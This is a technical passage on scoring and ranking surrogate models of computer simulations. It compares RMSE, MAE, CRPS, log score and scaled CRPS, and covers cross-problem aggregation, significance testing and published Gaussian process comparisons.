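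In the tests on held-out data, the more flexible covariance functions usually improved the RMSE as well, so we can't attribute the whole gain in CRPS to better error bars. The comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of the error bars used daily maximum temperatures across the United States. Two non-stationary models had about the same RMSE, and the one built on a neural network had a slightly better CRPS but took about twice as long to fit.

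### A few very large errors

RMSE and the CRPS can disagree even when neither surrogate gives error bars. Suppose surrogate C misses by 0.1 on 99% of the test runs and by 5 on the other 1%, while surrogate D misses by 0.3 every time. Both predict a single number for each run, so their CRPS equals their mean absolute error. C has the lower CRPS (0.149 against 0.3), but D has the lower RMSE (0.3 against about 0.51).

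| Surrogate | RMSE | MAE (= CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| C: error 0.1 on 99% of runs, 5 on 1% | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| D: error 0.3 on every run | 0.30 | 0.30 |

D scores much better on RMSE, and C scores much better on the CRPS. The 1% of runs that are bad account for 96% of C's mean squared error but only a third of its MAE.

The two scores can still rank the surrogates differently when both have error bars. If each surrogate is given the constant standard deviation $s$ that minimizes its CRPS, C scores about 0.11 and D about 0.18. This happens because the CRPS of a normal distribution grows with the square of the error when the error is much smaller than $s$, but increases one-for-one with the error when the error is much larger. For small errors, it is approximately $0.234s + 0.399\,(y-m)^2/s$.

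Which surrogate is better depends on the consequences of a large error. C is better for an engineer who wants a map of the output and will rerun the simulator wherever a value looks odd. D would be safer for a search that automatically picks the input with the lowest predicted cost, because one error of 5 in the wrong direction could lead it to a useless design.

Large errors like C's may come from a jump in the simulator's output that the surrogate smooths over, or from test inputs outside the range of the training runs. They may also come from simulator runs that crashed and returned nonsense, in which case D's advantage on RMSE is an artefact. The worst ten or so predictions are worth checking before deciding which score to trust.

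### Means and medians of skewed outputs

Suppose an output is log-normal and its logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its median is 1, and its mean is $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$, because a few large values pull the mean up. A surrogate that returns only the mean has a better RMSE but a worse MAE than one that returns only the median.

| Prediction | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 1.65 | 2.16 | 1.26 |
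| Median, 1 | 2.26 | 1.13 |

The two scores can rank models differently by accident when modellers fit a surrogate to the logarithm of an output. Suppose two modellers fit the same Gaussian process, which predicts that the logarithm has mean $m = 0$ and standard deviation $s = 1$. One converts the prediction back with $e^m$, the median of the output, and the other with $e^{m+s^2/2}$, the mean. The first gets the lower MAE and the second gets the lower RMSE. If they both report the whole log-normal distribution, they get the same CRPS, 0.86, which is lower than either MAE.

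The same cause explains the result in Gneiting's simulated market, where forecasting 0.05 every day narrowly beat forecasting the true mean on MAE. Reporting the median instead of the mean lowered the informed forecaster's MAE to 0.86, and the constant forecast no longer won.

Comparing a neural network's MAE with a Gaussian process's CRPS is unfair if the network was trained to minimise squared error on a skewed output. The network will have learned the mean, so its MAE will be higher than it had to be. The modeller can refit the network to minimise absolute error, or at least report both its RMSE and its MAE.

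### A random draw and the mean

Generative surrogates, such as diffusion models, produce random samples of the output instead of a formula for its distribution. Using a single sample as the prediction gives a much worse RMSE than using the mean. If the surrogate is calibrated, the sample and the true output are independent draws from the same distribution. Each has variance $\sigma^2$ around the mean, so the average squared distance between them is $2\sigma^2$, and the RMSE is $\sqrt{2}$ times the RMSE of the mean prediction. This holds for any distribution with a finite variance.

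The table shows what a perfectly calibrated surrogate with normal errors and σ = 1 would score, depending on what the modeller does with its output.

| Scored as the prediction | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| Average of nine draws | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| Exact mean | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Whole distribution | 1.00 | 0.56 |

(The first three rows are single numbers, so their CRPS is their MAE. The RMSE in the last row uses the mean of the distribution.)

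A surrogate that returns a single number and has an RMSE of 1.3 would be more accurate than one draw from this surrogate, but its RMSE would be 30% higher than that of this surrogate's mean. Papers that report an RMSE for a generative surrogate have to state whether it is for a single draw or a mean, and how many draws were averaged.

The draws can also be used to check calibration. If the ensemble is calibrated, the average of $M$ draws has an expected squared error of $(1+1/M)\sigma^2$, so a single draw should have $\sqrt{2M/(M+1)}$ times the RMSE of the average. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) applies this test to a climate emulator with nine draws. The expected ratio is 1.34, and the measured ratio five days ahead was between 1.33 and 1.35 for every variable. An ensemble could pass this test with the wrong spread at every input if the errors in spread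 cancelled out on average.

*RainFlow* (2026), which describes generative models that estimate rainfall from infrared images, shows how misleading the RMSE of a single draw can be. Single draws from two of these models had RMSEs of 1.98 and 1.97 millimetres per hour, against 1.48 for a conventional model that returns one smooth estimate. The paper attributes the difference to the expected penalty for random draws, which explains most of it. A draw from a calibrated model whose mean was as good as the smooth estimate would have an RMSE of $1.48 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.10$. The actual RMSEs are a little lower, which would imply error bars about 12% too narrow if the generative models' means were exactly as accurate as the smooth estimate.

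The opposite mistake is to reward a surrogate for being smooth. When the future state of a simulation is very uncertain, the average of all the possible states minimizes RMSE, but it may look like none of them. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) notes that an ensemble of identical blurry forecasts could have a good RMSE and still miss extreme events. The CRPS penalizes such an ensemble for having no spread. If the errors are normally distributed, its CRPS would be 41% worse than that of a calibrated ensemble with the same mean. *Kastor* (2026), which describes a generative emulator for physical simulations, avoids both problems by computing the RMSE of the ensemble's mean and reporting the ratio of spread to error separately.

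Formulas linking the CRPS to the RMSE also depend on this choice. Leung and colleagues define RMSE as the error of the individual ensemble members, so for a calibrated ensemble their CRPS is 0.399 times the RMSE instead of 0.564 times. (The formula with $h$ above is converted to the RMSE of the mean.) The member-based definition also makes the ratio more sensitive to the spread. If the spread is 5% too small, their ratio rises by 2.6%, almost entirely because the members of a narrower ensemble are closer to the truth, which lowers the RMSE. The CRPS rises by only 0.06%.

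### When two strictly proper scores disagree

Two strictly proper scores can also rank imperfect surrogates differently, because they measure distance from the true distribution in different ways. The CRPS uses the squared difference between the true and stated cumulative distribution functions, and the log score uses the average logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the stated density.

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, gives a simple example. The true outputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation that is too large by some factor, and the other has a standard deviation too small by the same factor. For a factor of two, the scores exceed those of the true distribution by these amounts:

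| Stated standard deviation | Excess CRPS | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.807 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.318 |

The narrow forecast has the better CRPS, and the wide one has the better log score. Du also compares them on the spherical score, a third strictly proper score that divides the density at the true output by a measure of how concentrated the distribution is, and they tie exactly.

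The log score penalizes the narrow forecast more heavily than the CRPS does when the true output is far from the forecast mean. If the true output is 5, the narrow forecast has a CRPS of 4.7 and the wide one 3.9, but their log scores are 50.2 and 4.7. An output of 5 is ten standard deviations from the narrow forecast's mean, where its density is almost zero. A single test run like this can decide a comparison on the log score but would hardly affect one on the CRPS. The same difference explains why, in Gneiting and Raftery's pressure forecasts, the log score was best at a larger spread than the CRPS was.

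Du concludes that forecasters should always report the log score, partly because it can be interpreted directly in terms of probabilities. This is a reasonable rule for Gaussian processes, whose predictions have a density. The log score can't be applied to a surrogate that returns a single number, and for one that returns samples, the score depends on how the modeller turns the samples into a density.

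*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) proves that all proper scores rank two forecasts the same way if both come from correct models with no parameter estimation error and one forecaster has all of the other's information and more. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score. In a simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), three forecasters reported the correct distribution given what they knew, and each knew more than the last. The CRPS and the log score both ranked the better-informed forecasters higher, as Patton's result implies.

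Surrogates almost never meet these conditions. The covariance function of a Gaussian process is only an approximation, and its parameters are estimated from a limited number of runs. Two surrogates fitted to the same runs share the same information, so if both were correct and had no estimation error, they would give the same distributions and would tie on either score. If their distributions differ, at least one is misspecified or has estimation error, and the choice of score can matter.

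Even two versions of the CRPS can rank the same forecasts differently. Patton simulated 10,000 daily returns from a stock whose losses could be much larger than its gains. One forecast was a normal distribution with a variance estimated from the last 100 days. The other used the last 100 returns as its distribution, which can capture the skew but is noisier. The normal forecast scored better when the CRPS gave equal weight to both tails, but the other scored better when most of the weight was on large losses.

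Ehm and colleagues provide a way to check whether a ranking of mean predictions depends on the score. Under mild conditions, every score that is lowest on average at the true mean is a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each threshold θ. The elementary score is the distance from θ to the true output if θ lies between the prediction and the output, and zero otherwise. Squared error weights all thresholds equally. The modeller plots each surrogate's average elementary score against θ, in what Ehm and colleagues call a Murphy diagram. If one surrogate's curve is lower everywhere, that surrogate ranks first under every score in the family, which *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) calls dominance. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight each threshold gets.

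The threshold form of the CRPS allows a similar plot for whole distributions, with the average Brier score at each threshold in place of the elementary score. If one surrogate's curve is lower at every threshold, that surrogate has the better CRPS however the thresholds are weighted. In Patton's example the curves would have to cross.

### Finding the cause

When RMSE and the CRPS rank two surrogates differently, the modeller can find out why by changing one thing at a time and rescoring. It helps to confirm first that both RMSEs were computed from predictive means rather than random draws.

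The next step is to compute the MAE of each surrogate's median, which ignores the error bars. If the MAE ranks the surrogates as the CRPS does, the error bars are probably not the main cause of the disagreement. The ratio of MAE to RMSE then helps to show whether the cause is a few large errors or skewed outputs. The ratio is 0.80 for normal errors, 1 for surrogate D, which always misses by the same amount, and 0.29 for surrogate C, which has rare large errors. If the surrogates have similar ratios, or if the predictions are skewed, the modeller should check that the RMSE uses means and the MAE uses medians for both surrogates.

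If the MAE agrees with RMSE instead, the error bars are causing the disagreement. To see whether they are too narrow or too wide overall, the modeller multiplies all of a surrogate's standard deviations by one factor, chosen so that the squared errors divided by the rescaled variances average 1, a rule Petit and colleagues describe for Gaussian processes. If the rescaled surrogates rank the same on the CRPS as on RMSE, the overall spread was the cause. If they don't, the modeller replaces each surrogate's standard deviations with a single constant. If the rankings then agree, one surrogate's error bars were tracking its accuracy better than the other's. The factor and the constant should come from different runs than the ones used for scoring, or the adjusted surrogates will look better than they are.

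It is important to check for large errors before rescaling. For surrogate C, a few errors of 5 dominate the average, so the rule gives a standard deviation of 0.51, five times the typical error. C's CRPS would then be 0.17 instead of the 0.11 it can reach with narrower error bars, and its lead over D would almost disappear.

The formula with $g(k)$ can also show how much each cause contributes. Leutbecher and Haiden split the difference between two CRPS values into parts due to the size of the errors, the dispersion ratio and bias, by changing one of these at a time. For surrogates A and B above, raising the RMSE from 1.00 to 1.05 while keeping $k$ at 0.5 adds 0.030 to the CRPS. Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 1 then subtracts 0.048. The total is −0.018, so B's better error bars lower the CRPS by more than its larger errors raise it. The order of the steps slightly affects the parts but not the total.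 Changing $k$ first gives −0.046 for $k$ and 0.028 for the RMSE.

ECMWF has used this method on its own forecasts. Leutbecher and Haiden's *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill* describes a new version of its weather model that was better than the old one in general but had a CRPS several percent worse for temperatures high above the tropics. In the split, 86% of the deterioration came from a change in bias, 14% from larger errors in the ensemble mean, and less than 0.1% from the spread. The bias had changed by less than 0.1 degrees, but it was already about as large as the random error, so even a small change mattered. The formula assumes normal errors and a constant spread. It was a good approximation for these temperatures but would be a poor one for a surrogate like C, where rescoring is more reliable.

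## From single scores to a ranking

To show that one surrogate is better than another, a modeller averages scores over the test runs, combines the averages from different problems, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The ranking of two surrogates can change at any of these steps, even when every individual score is correct.

### Problems with different units

The CRPS and RMSE are in the units of the output, so a plain average over several problems mostly reflects the problem with the largest scores. For example, two surrogates, A and B, might be tested on two simulators whose outputs have standard deviations of 1 and 100. A has a CRPS of 0.10 on the first problem and 30 on the second, while B has 0.20 and 29. B has the lower average, 14.6 against 15.05, because its lead of 1 on the second problem outweighs A's lead of 0.1 on the first.

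Dividing each score by the output's standard deviation gives 0.10 and 0.30 for A, and 0.20 and 0.29 for B, so A now has the lower average, 0.20 against 0.245. Averaging the unscaled scores would be right if both outputs were costs in dollars, since an error of 1 would then matter equally in both problems, but it makes no sense if one output is a temperature and the other a pressure. Rumsey and colleagues rescale every output to a variance of 1 for this reason. This fails for an output that never changes, as in a few of their test functions, because its standard deviation is zero.

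Another option is to divide by the score of a baseline model. The ECMWF memorandum defines the CRPS skill score as

$$1 - \frac{\text{CRPS}}{\text{CRPS}_{\text{baseline}}},$$

which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than the baseline, and negative for a worse one. If the baseline always returns a normal distribution with the output's overall mean and variance, its CRPS is 0.564 times the output's standard deviation, so the skill score ranks surrogates in the same way as division by the standard deviation. With other baselines, a skill of 0.5 could mean a good surrogate or a poor baseline.

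The choice of baseline can even decide the winner. Suppose one surrogate scores 1 and 4 on two problems and another scores 2 and 2. The second has ratios of 2 and 0.5 to the first, which average 1.25. The first has ratios of 0.5 and 2 to the second, which also average 1.25, so each looks 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both directions, a tie. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 time series forecasting tasks, uses the geometric mean because the resulting ranking doesn't depend on the baseline. It also limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme task can't dominate the average.

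The scores must be averaged over the test runs before dividing, because dividing run by run gives a measure that is no longer proper. The epidemic simulator from earlier produces no cases with probability 0.6 and 10,000 cases with probability 0.4. A baseline that gives no cases a probability of 0.8 has a CRPS of 400 when there are none and 6,400 when there is an outbreak. Dividing each run's score by the baseline's therefore gives outbreaks much less weight. A surrogate with exactly the right probabilities gets an average ratio of 2.63, worse than the baseline's 1, while the best ratio, 0.60, goes to a surrogate that gives no cases a probability of 0.96. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, warn that skill scores are generally improper. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain that multiplying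 a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome rewards forecasters for shifting probability towards the heavily weighted outcomes.

### Ratios to the best model and average ranks

Rumsey and colleagues also divide each emulator's CRPS by the lowest CRPS that any emulator achieved on the same problem. This needs no baseline, but a ratio of 1 may only mean that an emulator was the best of a bad group. The ratios also become unstable when scores are close to zero, which is common for noise-free simulators. If the lowest CRPS is 0.00001, an emulator with a CRPS of 0.0001 has a ratio of 10, although hardly any user would notice the difference. Rumsey and colleagues therefore add 0.001 to both scores, which reduces this ratio to 1.09, and cap the ratios at 1,000.

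The added constant can change the conclusions. One experiment compared 32 settings of an emulator that fits a small Gaussian process around each prediction point. Scaling the nugget to the data seemed to improve results substantially, but without the added constant, the differences between settings became negligible, and in some cases the default nugget did better.

Average rank does not depend on the scores' units. The modeller ranks the surrogates on each problem and averages the ranks. Shchur and colleagues show that this gives the same order as the average win rate, which is the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. But ranks ignore how far apart the scores are. A's score is half of B's on the first problem, and B's score is only 3% lower than A's on the second, but A and B tie because each ranks first once and second once.

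Ranks and ratios to the best model also depend on which other surrogates are in the comparison. Suppose a third surrogate scores 0.15 on the first problem and 0.5 on the second. The table shows how A and B compare before and after it is added. Lower is better except for the skill score.

| Summary over the two problems | A | B | A, with the third surrogate | B, with the third surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
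| Average CRPS | 15.05 | 14.60 | 15.05 | 14.60 |
| Average CRPS divided by the output's standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.245 | 0.20 | 0.245 |
| Average skill score (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean of the CRPS | 1.73 | 2.41 | 1.73 | 2.41 |
| Average ratio to the best surrogate | 1.02 | 1.50 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Adding the third surrogate moves B ahead of A on the average ratio and A ahead of B on the average rank, although neither A nor B has changed. Both are now about 60 times worse than the best surrogate on the second problem, so B's small lead there outweighs A's large lead on the first problem in the average ratio.

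Real benchmarks show similar disagreements. On fev-bench, the forecasting model FlowState had a higher win rate than the model TabPFN-TS (73.3% against 69.7%), but TabPFN-TS reduced error more relative to the baseline (41.5% against 39.9%). Both figures use a quantile score closely related to the CRPS. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compared several ways of combining accuracies and found that one model's rank depended on the method. Averaging ranks can reward a model for narrow wins on many tasks and barely penalize it for large losses on others. One method in the paper groups accuracies into bins 1% wide before ranking, so models in the same bin tie.

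All of these summaries need a score for every surrogate on every problem. If a surrogate crashes on the hardest problems and the modeller leaves those out, its average improves. Shchur and colleagues replace a failed result with the baseline's score, and Rumsey and colleagues use the score of a simple model that ignores the inputs. One of Rumsey and colleagues' Gaussian process emulators was too slow for all but eleven of the real datasets, and with these replacements its ranking suffered because of its speed as well as its accuracy.

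### Averages within one problem

Cross-validation gives one RMSE per fold, and the ranking of surrogates can depend on whether a modeller averages these or pools all the errors into a single RMSE. Suppose one surrogate has RMSEs of 1 and 3 on two folds of equal size, and another has 2.1 on both. The first has the lower average, 2.0 against 2.1. Pooling averages the squared errors before taking the root, which gives the first surrogate $\sqrt{(1+9)/2} = 2.24$, so the second has the lower pooled RMSE. The average also depends on the number of folds. With one run per fold, each RMSE is an absolute error and the average is the MAE. The pooled RMSE is the safer choice, because it ranks surrogates by mean squared error. The CRPS avoids this problem when the folds are equal in size, because the average over folds is then the same as the pooled average. Using the median instead of the mean can also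 affect how often a surrogate ranks first. When Rumsey and colleagues compared the faster emulators across all their real datasets, the leading one came first less often by median CRPS than by mean CRPS.

Test runs within one problem can also differ in scale. Bolin and Wallin show that the penalty for a given small relative mistake is proportional to the standard deviation for the CRPS and MAE, and to the variance for mean squared error. The same relative mistake therefore adds 10 times as much to the CRPS, and 100 times as much to the mean squared error, for a test output with a standard deviation of 1 as for one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

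For example, suppose surrogate A is exactly right about the second output but gives the first a standard deviation four times too small, so that its 95% intervals there would contain only about 38% of the outcomes. Surrogate B is right about the first output but gives the second a standard deviation 1.5 times too large. A's error adds 0.012 to its expected CRPS on the first output, and B's adds 0.028 on the second, so A ranks ahead on CRPS despite being badly overconfident.

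When the training runs are unevenly spaced and the modeller predicts each run from the others, the isolated runs have the widest predictive distributions, so they count most in the average CRPS. Bolin and Wallin found a similar imbalance in a model of pedestrian counts on 227 streets in Stockholm. Leaving out about 20 of the streets with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS. Whether this imbalance is a fault depends on the purpose. A planner who wants to know the total number of pedestrians, for example, should care most about busy streets.

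### The scaled CRPS

Bolin and Wallin propose a version of the CRPS, the scaled CRPS or SCRPS, that gives equal weight to equal relative mistakes. With the sign changed so that lower is better, it is

$$\text{SCRPS}(F, y) = \frac{E|X-y|}{E|X-X'|} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the predictive distribution, as in the distance form of the CRPS. The first term measures the distance to the truth relative to the predicted spread, so a miss of 2 costs less if the surrogate expected large errors. That term alone would reward very wide distributions, and the logarithm prevents this by penalizing spread. The SCRPS is strictly proper for outputs with a finite mean, and modellers can estimate it from samples because it uses the same two averages as the CRPS.

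In the example with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the overconfident surrogate's mistake adds 1.22 to its expected SCRPS and the other's adds 0.05, so the ranking reverses. These penalties don't depend on scale, because changing the units adds the same constant to every surrogate's score. Modellers can therefore compare surrogates across problems with different units without normalising first. The SCRPS also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. For normal errors, halving the correct standard deviation adds 0.23 to the expected score and doubling it adds 0.14, whereas the CRPS penalizes doubling more.

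Bolin and Wallin give an example in which two surrogates both badly miss one of two outputs. The true values are 0 and 0.5. The first surrogate predicts means of 0 and 5 with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.8, and the second predicts means of 0 and 4.9 with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.85. On the output that both predict correctly, the first surrogate's standard deviation is ten times smaller, but its CRPS is only 0.02 lower than the second's. The second surrogate is slightly less wrong about the other output, where its CRPS is 0.13 lower, so it has the lower average CRPS (1.97 against 2.02). The first surrogate has the better SCRPS, 1.70 against 2.09.

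They also simulated data from a known model to see how often each score ranked that model above others with a wrong parameter. In a time series with changing volatility, the SCRPS and the log score ranked the models correctly about equally often, and the CRPS did so considerably less often. All three would identify the right model with enough data, but cases with a large spread make the average CRPS noisier.

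The SCRPS has several drawbacks. It divides by the predicted spread, so it can't score a surrogate that returns a single number or an ensemble whose samples are all equal. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant to the spread inside the logarithm and adjusting the rest of the formula to match, but the results then depend on the constant. The SCRPS is also not in the units of the output, so it can't be compared with an MAE. For noise-free simulators, it can give a lot of weight to errors that are too small to matter. For example, a surrogate that misses by 0.002 with a predicted standard deviation of 0.0002 gets the full penalty for a ten-standard-deviation miss, even if the output ranges over several units.

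### Whether a lead is larger than the noise

A different set of test runs would have given different averages. The right way to judge one surrogate's lead over another is to look at the differences between their scores on the same test runs. The table shows the CRPS of two surrogates, again called A and B, on eight test runs.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
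| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B − A | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A's average is 8% lower, and A wins five of the eight runs. The differences have an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.104, so the standard error of the average is $0.104/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.037$. Using Student's t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors either side of 0.05, from about −0.04 to 0.14. The interval includes zero, so we can't tell from these runs which surrogate is better. If the average and the standard deviation stayed the same, it would take about 20 runs for the interval to exclude zero.

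Treating the two rows as separate samples would give a standard error of 0.20, more than five times as large. Run 5 is hard for both surrogates and run 4 is easy for both, and taking differences removes this shared variation. Two surrogates' separate error bars can therefore overlap even when one is clearly better. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, compares models by their paired differences for this reason.

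The Diebold–Mariano test, which economists use widely, is a version of this calculation. Let $\bar d$ be the average score difference over $n$ cases and $\hat\sigma^2$ an estimate of its long-run variance. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma}.$$

If the two forecasts are equally good, $t$ is approximately standard normal for large $n$, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. In the example, $t$ is 1.37. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) notes that the approximation needs as many test cases as possible. The eight in the example are far too few. The test works with any score, but with some scores it needs fewer test cases to detect a difference. Lerch and colleagues show that if one of the two distributions is the true one, a one-sided test on the log score is close to the most powerful test possible.

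The plain standard error assumes that the differences are independent. *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2022) uses it for electricity prices one day ahead. For forecasts $k$ steps ahead, neighbouring differences are usually correlated because the forecast periods overlap. One estimator that Lerch and colleagues describe allows for this with

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\hat\gamma_j,$$

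where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ steps apart. With positive correlation, the variance is larger and the test is more cautious. Sometimes the correlation fades too slowly for this to work well. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) cites a finding by McCracken that this is the most frequent problem with the test in economic data.

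The same problem arises for surrogates when one simulator run provides many scores, such as one for each time step or grid cell. If the eight columns above were eight runs, each with four neighbouring grid cells that had nearly identical scores, the modeller would have 32 differences with the same average, a standard error of 0.017 and a $t$ of 2.9. The lead would look significant, although the three extra cells per run add almost no information. Averaging the cells in each run first restores the correct standard error of 0.037. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark that includes forecasts from wearable devices, handles the problem by resampling whole participants, with all of their days, instead of single days. For surrogates that are already fitted, the modeller can avoid the problem by picking test inputs independently at random and scoring one output for each.

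The standard error over test runs covers only the choice of test runs, for two surrogates fitted to one set of training runs. A different training set could reverse the result, so a claim that one *method* is better has to allow for the training runs too. Rumsey and colleagues repeat each test function ten times with new training data. Even an interval that covers many datasets can miss this variation, and *TabReliBench* notes that its own intervals don't reflect new training splits.

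A modeller who wants to claim that a ranking holds for problems in general can resample the problems. Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks with replacement from their 100, recompute the comparison between each pair of models, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each comparison. Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of the rest, but the models in second and third place, which cut the baseline's error by 42.6% and 42.2%, were too close to separate. Either could have come second with a different mix of tasks.

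A real lead can also be too small to matter. Surrogates and test functions both take little compute to run, so a modeller can add test points until almost any difference is statistically significant. Rumsey and colleagues suggest that, on outputs scaled to a variance of 1, all CRPS values below about 0.001 are equally good for many applications. A lead of 0.0002 in that range could pass any significance test, but it would be a poor reason to choose a slower surrogate.

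## What comparisons of surrogate models have found

The surrogate with the best RMSE usually also has the best CRPS. This was true in seven of the eight comparisons in the table, and the eighth was close to a tie. The coverage of the stated intervals sometimes differed far more between surrogates than either score did.

| Comparison | What competed | Same winner on RMSE and the CRPS? | Did that winner also have the best coverage? |
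|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, 48 problems together | Six ways of choosing a Gaussian process's parameters | Yes | Yes |
| *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, simulated data | Eight surrogates | Yes | Yes |
| The same review, tin experiment, shape of the curves | Seven surrogates | Yes | – |
| The same review, tin experiment, timing of the curves | Seven surrogates | Yes | – |
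| *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, swirling flow | Two neural emulators | Yes | No |
| The same study, rising smoke | Two neural emulators | Yes | Yes |
| The same study, reacting chemicals | Two neural emulators | No | Only the CRPS winner did |
| The same study, quantum fluid | Two neural emulators | Yes | Yes |

In most of these comparisons, the RMSEs were too far apart for the surrogates' error bars to make the CRPS rank them differently. In the four comparisons of neural emulators, for example, one model's RMSE was between 14% and 55% higher than the other's. Eight comparisons from three studies are too few to show how often the two scores would rank surrogates with closer RMSEs differently.

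### Choosing the parameters of a Gaussian process

Fitting a Gaussian process means choosing the parameters of its covariance function from the simulator runs. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters under which the observed runs are most probable. Leave-one-out methods predict each run from the others and pick the parameters with the best average score. Petit and colleagues tried squared error, the log score and the CRPS as leave-one-out scores. They also tried generalised cross-validation, a variant of leave-one-out squared error that gives less weight to isolated runs, and a hybrid that uses maximum likelihood for most parameters and leave-one-out squared error for the smoothness of the function.

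Their 48 problems came from 16 test cases, each tried with 10, 20 and 50 runs per input variable. Four cases were outputs of a six-input simulator of an electronic filter, and twelve were standard test problems with one to eight inputs. They repeated most problems 100 times, with different runs or different functions of the same type, and scored the predictions at about 10,000 new points.

The methods ranked in the same order by CRPS and by squared error, and in almost the same order by the interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and values that fall outside them. Maximum likelihood came first on all three scores and generalised cross-validation came last, though most average scores were within a factor of two of the best method's. Choosing parameters by leave-one-out squared error gave clearly larger squared errors at new points than maximum likelihood did, so choosing parameters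 by a score did not guarantee the best result on that score.

The table shows the results for one output of the filter simulator, with 60 runs. Petit and colleagues scaled the output to a variance of 1. The RMSE is the root of the squared error averaged over 100 repetitions.

| How the parameters were chosen | RMSE | Interval score (95%) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.0041 | 0.0195 | 96.3% |
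| Hybrid | 0.0045 | 0.0218 | 93.0% |
| Leave-one-out log score | 0.0046 | 0.0215 | 83.8% |
| Leave-one-out CRPS | 0.0048 | 0.0243 | 82.4% |
| Generalised cross-validation | 0.0052 | 0.0250 | 82.8% |
| Leave-one-out squared error | 0.0058 | 0.0282 | 82.4% |

The methods rank in the same order by RMSE and by interval score, except for the hybrid and the leave-one-out log score, which are nearly tied on both. The first two methods have about the right coverage, but the intervals from the other four miss the true value more than three times as often as they should.

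For normal errors, coverage of 82.4% would mean a dispersion ratio $k$ of about 0.69, which raises the CRPS by about 3%. The leave-one-out CRPS method had a 16% higher RMSE than maximum likelihood, so most of the difference in CRPS between them would come from accuracy. A modeller could therefore rank the methods correctly by CRPS and still not notice that four of the six were overconfident.

Correct error bars have the best expected CRPS, but choosing parameters by the CRPS still produced overconfident ones, probably because the method fits nine parameters to only 60 runs. The parameters then fit those runs unusually well, so the leave-one-out errors are smaller than the errors at new points, and error bars set to match them are too narrow. The leave-one-out squared error method also uses leave-one-out errors to set the overall variance, and it had the same coverage.

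Petit and colleagues found the choice of covariance function more important than the choice of method, and the same filter problem shows why. They used the Matérn family, in which a parameter ν sets the assumed smoothness of the function. These are the results of maximum likelihood on that problem for three values of ν.

| Smoothness ν | RMSE | Interval score (95%) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
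| 1/2 (very rough) | 0.160 | 1.05 | 99.3% |
| 5/2 | 0.0041 | 0.0191 | 96.5% |
| Infinite (perfectly smooth) | 0.0070 | 0.0416 | 76.3% |

The RMSE of the roughest model was 39 times that of the model with ν = 5/2. With ν fixed at 5/2, the RMSEs of the methods differed by at most about 20%, excluding one that aligns the covariance matrix with the outputs, which did badly on every problem. On problems where scores varied a lot, ν typically explained over 80% of the variation, and the choice of method explained almost none. Petit and colleagues therefore recommend choosing ν by maximum likelihood along with the other parameters.

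Coverage can also make a worse model look better. The roughest model's coverage is closer to 95% than the smoothest model's, but its RMSE is 23 times higher and its interval score is 25 times higher. The smoothest model is much better even though it is badly overconfident.

### Surrogates of different types

Petit and colleagues' models were all Gaussian processes, so they gave the same kind of predictive distribution. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* compares eight surrogates of several types on simulated data with 12 inputs and 15 outputs. Each output is the sum of two standard test functions plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The comparison uses 500 runs and five-fold cross-validation.

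Bayesian projection pursuit regression (BayesPPR) came second to the full Gaussian process on both RMSE and the CRPS. BayesPPR adds up curves that each depend on one weighted sum of the inputs. A polynomial surrogate did little better than a linear model on either score, probably because it overfitted.

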